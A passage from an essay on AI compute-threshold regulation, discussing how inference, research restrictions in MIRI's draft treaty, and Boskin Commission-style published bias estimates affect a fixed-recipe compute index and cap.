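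Erben and colleagues would exclude inference after training from developers' thresholds, since users often choose how much of it to buy. A regulator setting a cap still has to estimate the effect of that inference. As a modest first step, it could require developers to publish their models' test results at several inference budgets, which would improve the index without limiting anyone's use of inference.

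### Restricting research

A fixed-recipe index would be more accurate if the law stopped developers from improving the recipe. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research partly for this reason. MIRI expects training compute to track capability better once algorithmic progress slows, and thinks the treaty would also somewhat limit improvements in data quality.

Inspectors would probably enforce this with a whitelist of algorithms that existed before the agreement. They would flag newer algorithms in monitored runs, which are those above 10²² FLOP. The efficiency factor A would then have less room to grow, and the regulator would not need to lower the cap as often.

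But a whitelist would still let developers make more use of methods that predate the agreement, such as filtering, rewriting web pages, distillation and long inference. If they did so after the cap took effect, a fixed-recipe index would miss the resulting jump. Research restrictions therefore limit later growth more than they limit the first round of substitution. An inspector could also recognise a new algorithm more easily than a better collection of textbooks.

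MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the algorithms and data from before the agreement, or with 10²² FLOP using the results of illicit research. It expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, during which efficiency would keep improving. It also warns that restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research became widespread.

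Restricting efficiency research could have large downsides. This research makes useful AI cheaper, and inspectors would have to judge which work to forbid. The draft allows exceptions for work such as safety evaluations and medical technology, but each exception needs a boundary, and a better training method developed for medicine might work just as well in other fields.

### Publishing the remaining error

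A regulator could also follow the Boskin Commission's example and publish an estimate of the index's bias with a plausible range. A panel would estimate the gain from each unmeasured input, allow for overlap between them, and state which figures come from experiments and which from judgement. It would need to separate one-time jumps from yearly growth.

In the earlier illustration, ignoring substitution left the cap 10 to 90 times too loose, depending on how much the gains overlap. Dividing that cap by 25 would leave it between 2.5 times too tight and 3.6 times too loose. A regulator more worried about dangerous models than lost benefits could divide it by 90 and accept that it might be as much as nine times too tight.

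Leaving the bias out of the calculation amounts to estimating it at zero, which the experiments on data alone show is too low. Critics could still object that much of the estimate would be guesswork, as critics of the Boskin Commission said of its figures for quality. With a range of 10 to 90, companies could also lobby for one end and advocates of a stricter cap for the other.

The panel should also revise its estimates on a fixed schedule. A contest in which one team follows the old recipe would give the panel a direct measurement to check those estimates against, much as the chained index did for the CPI.
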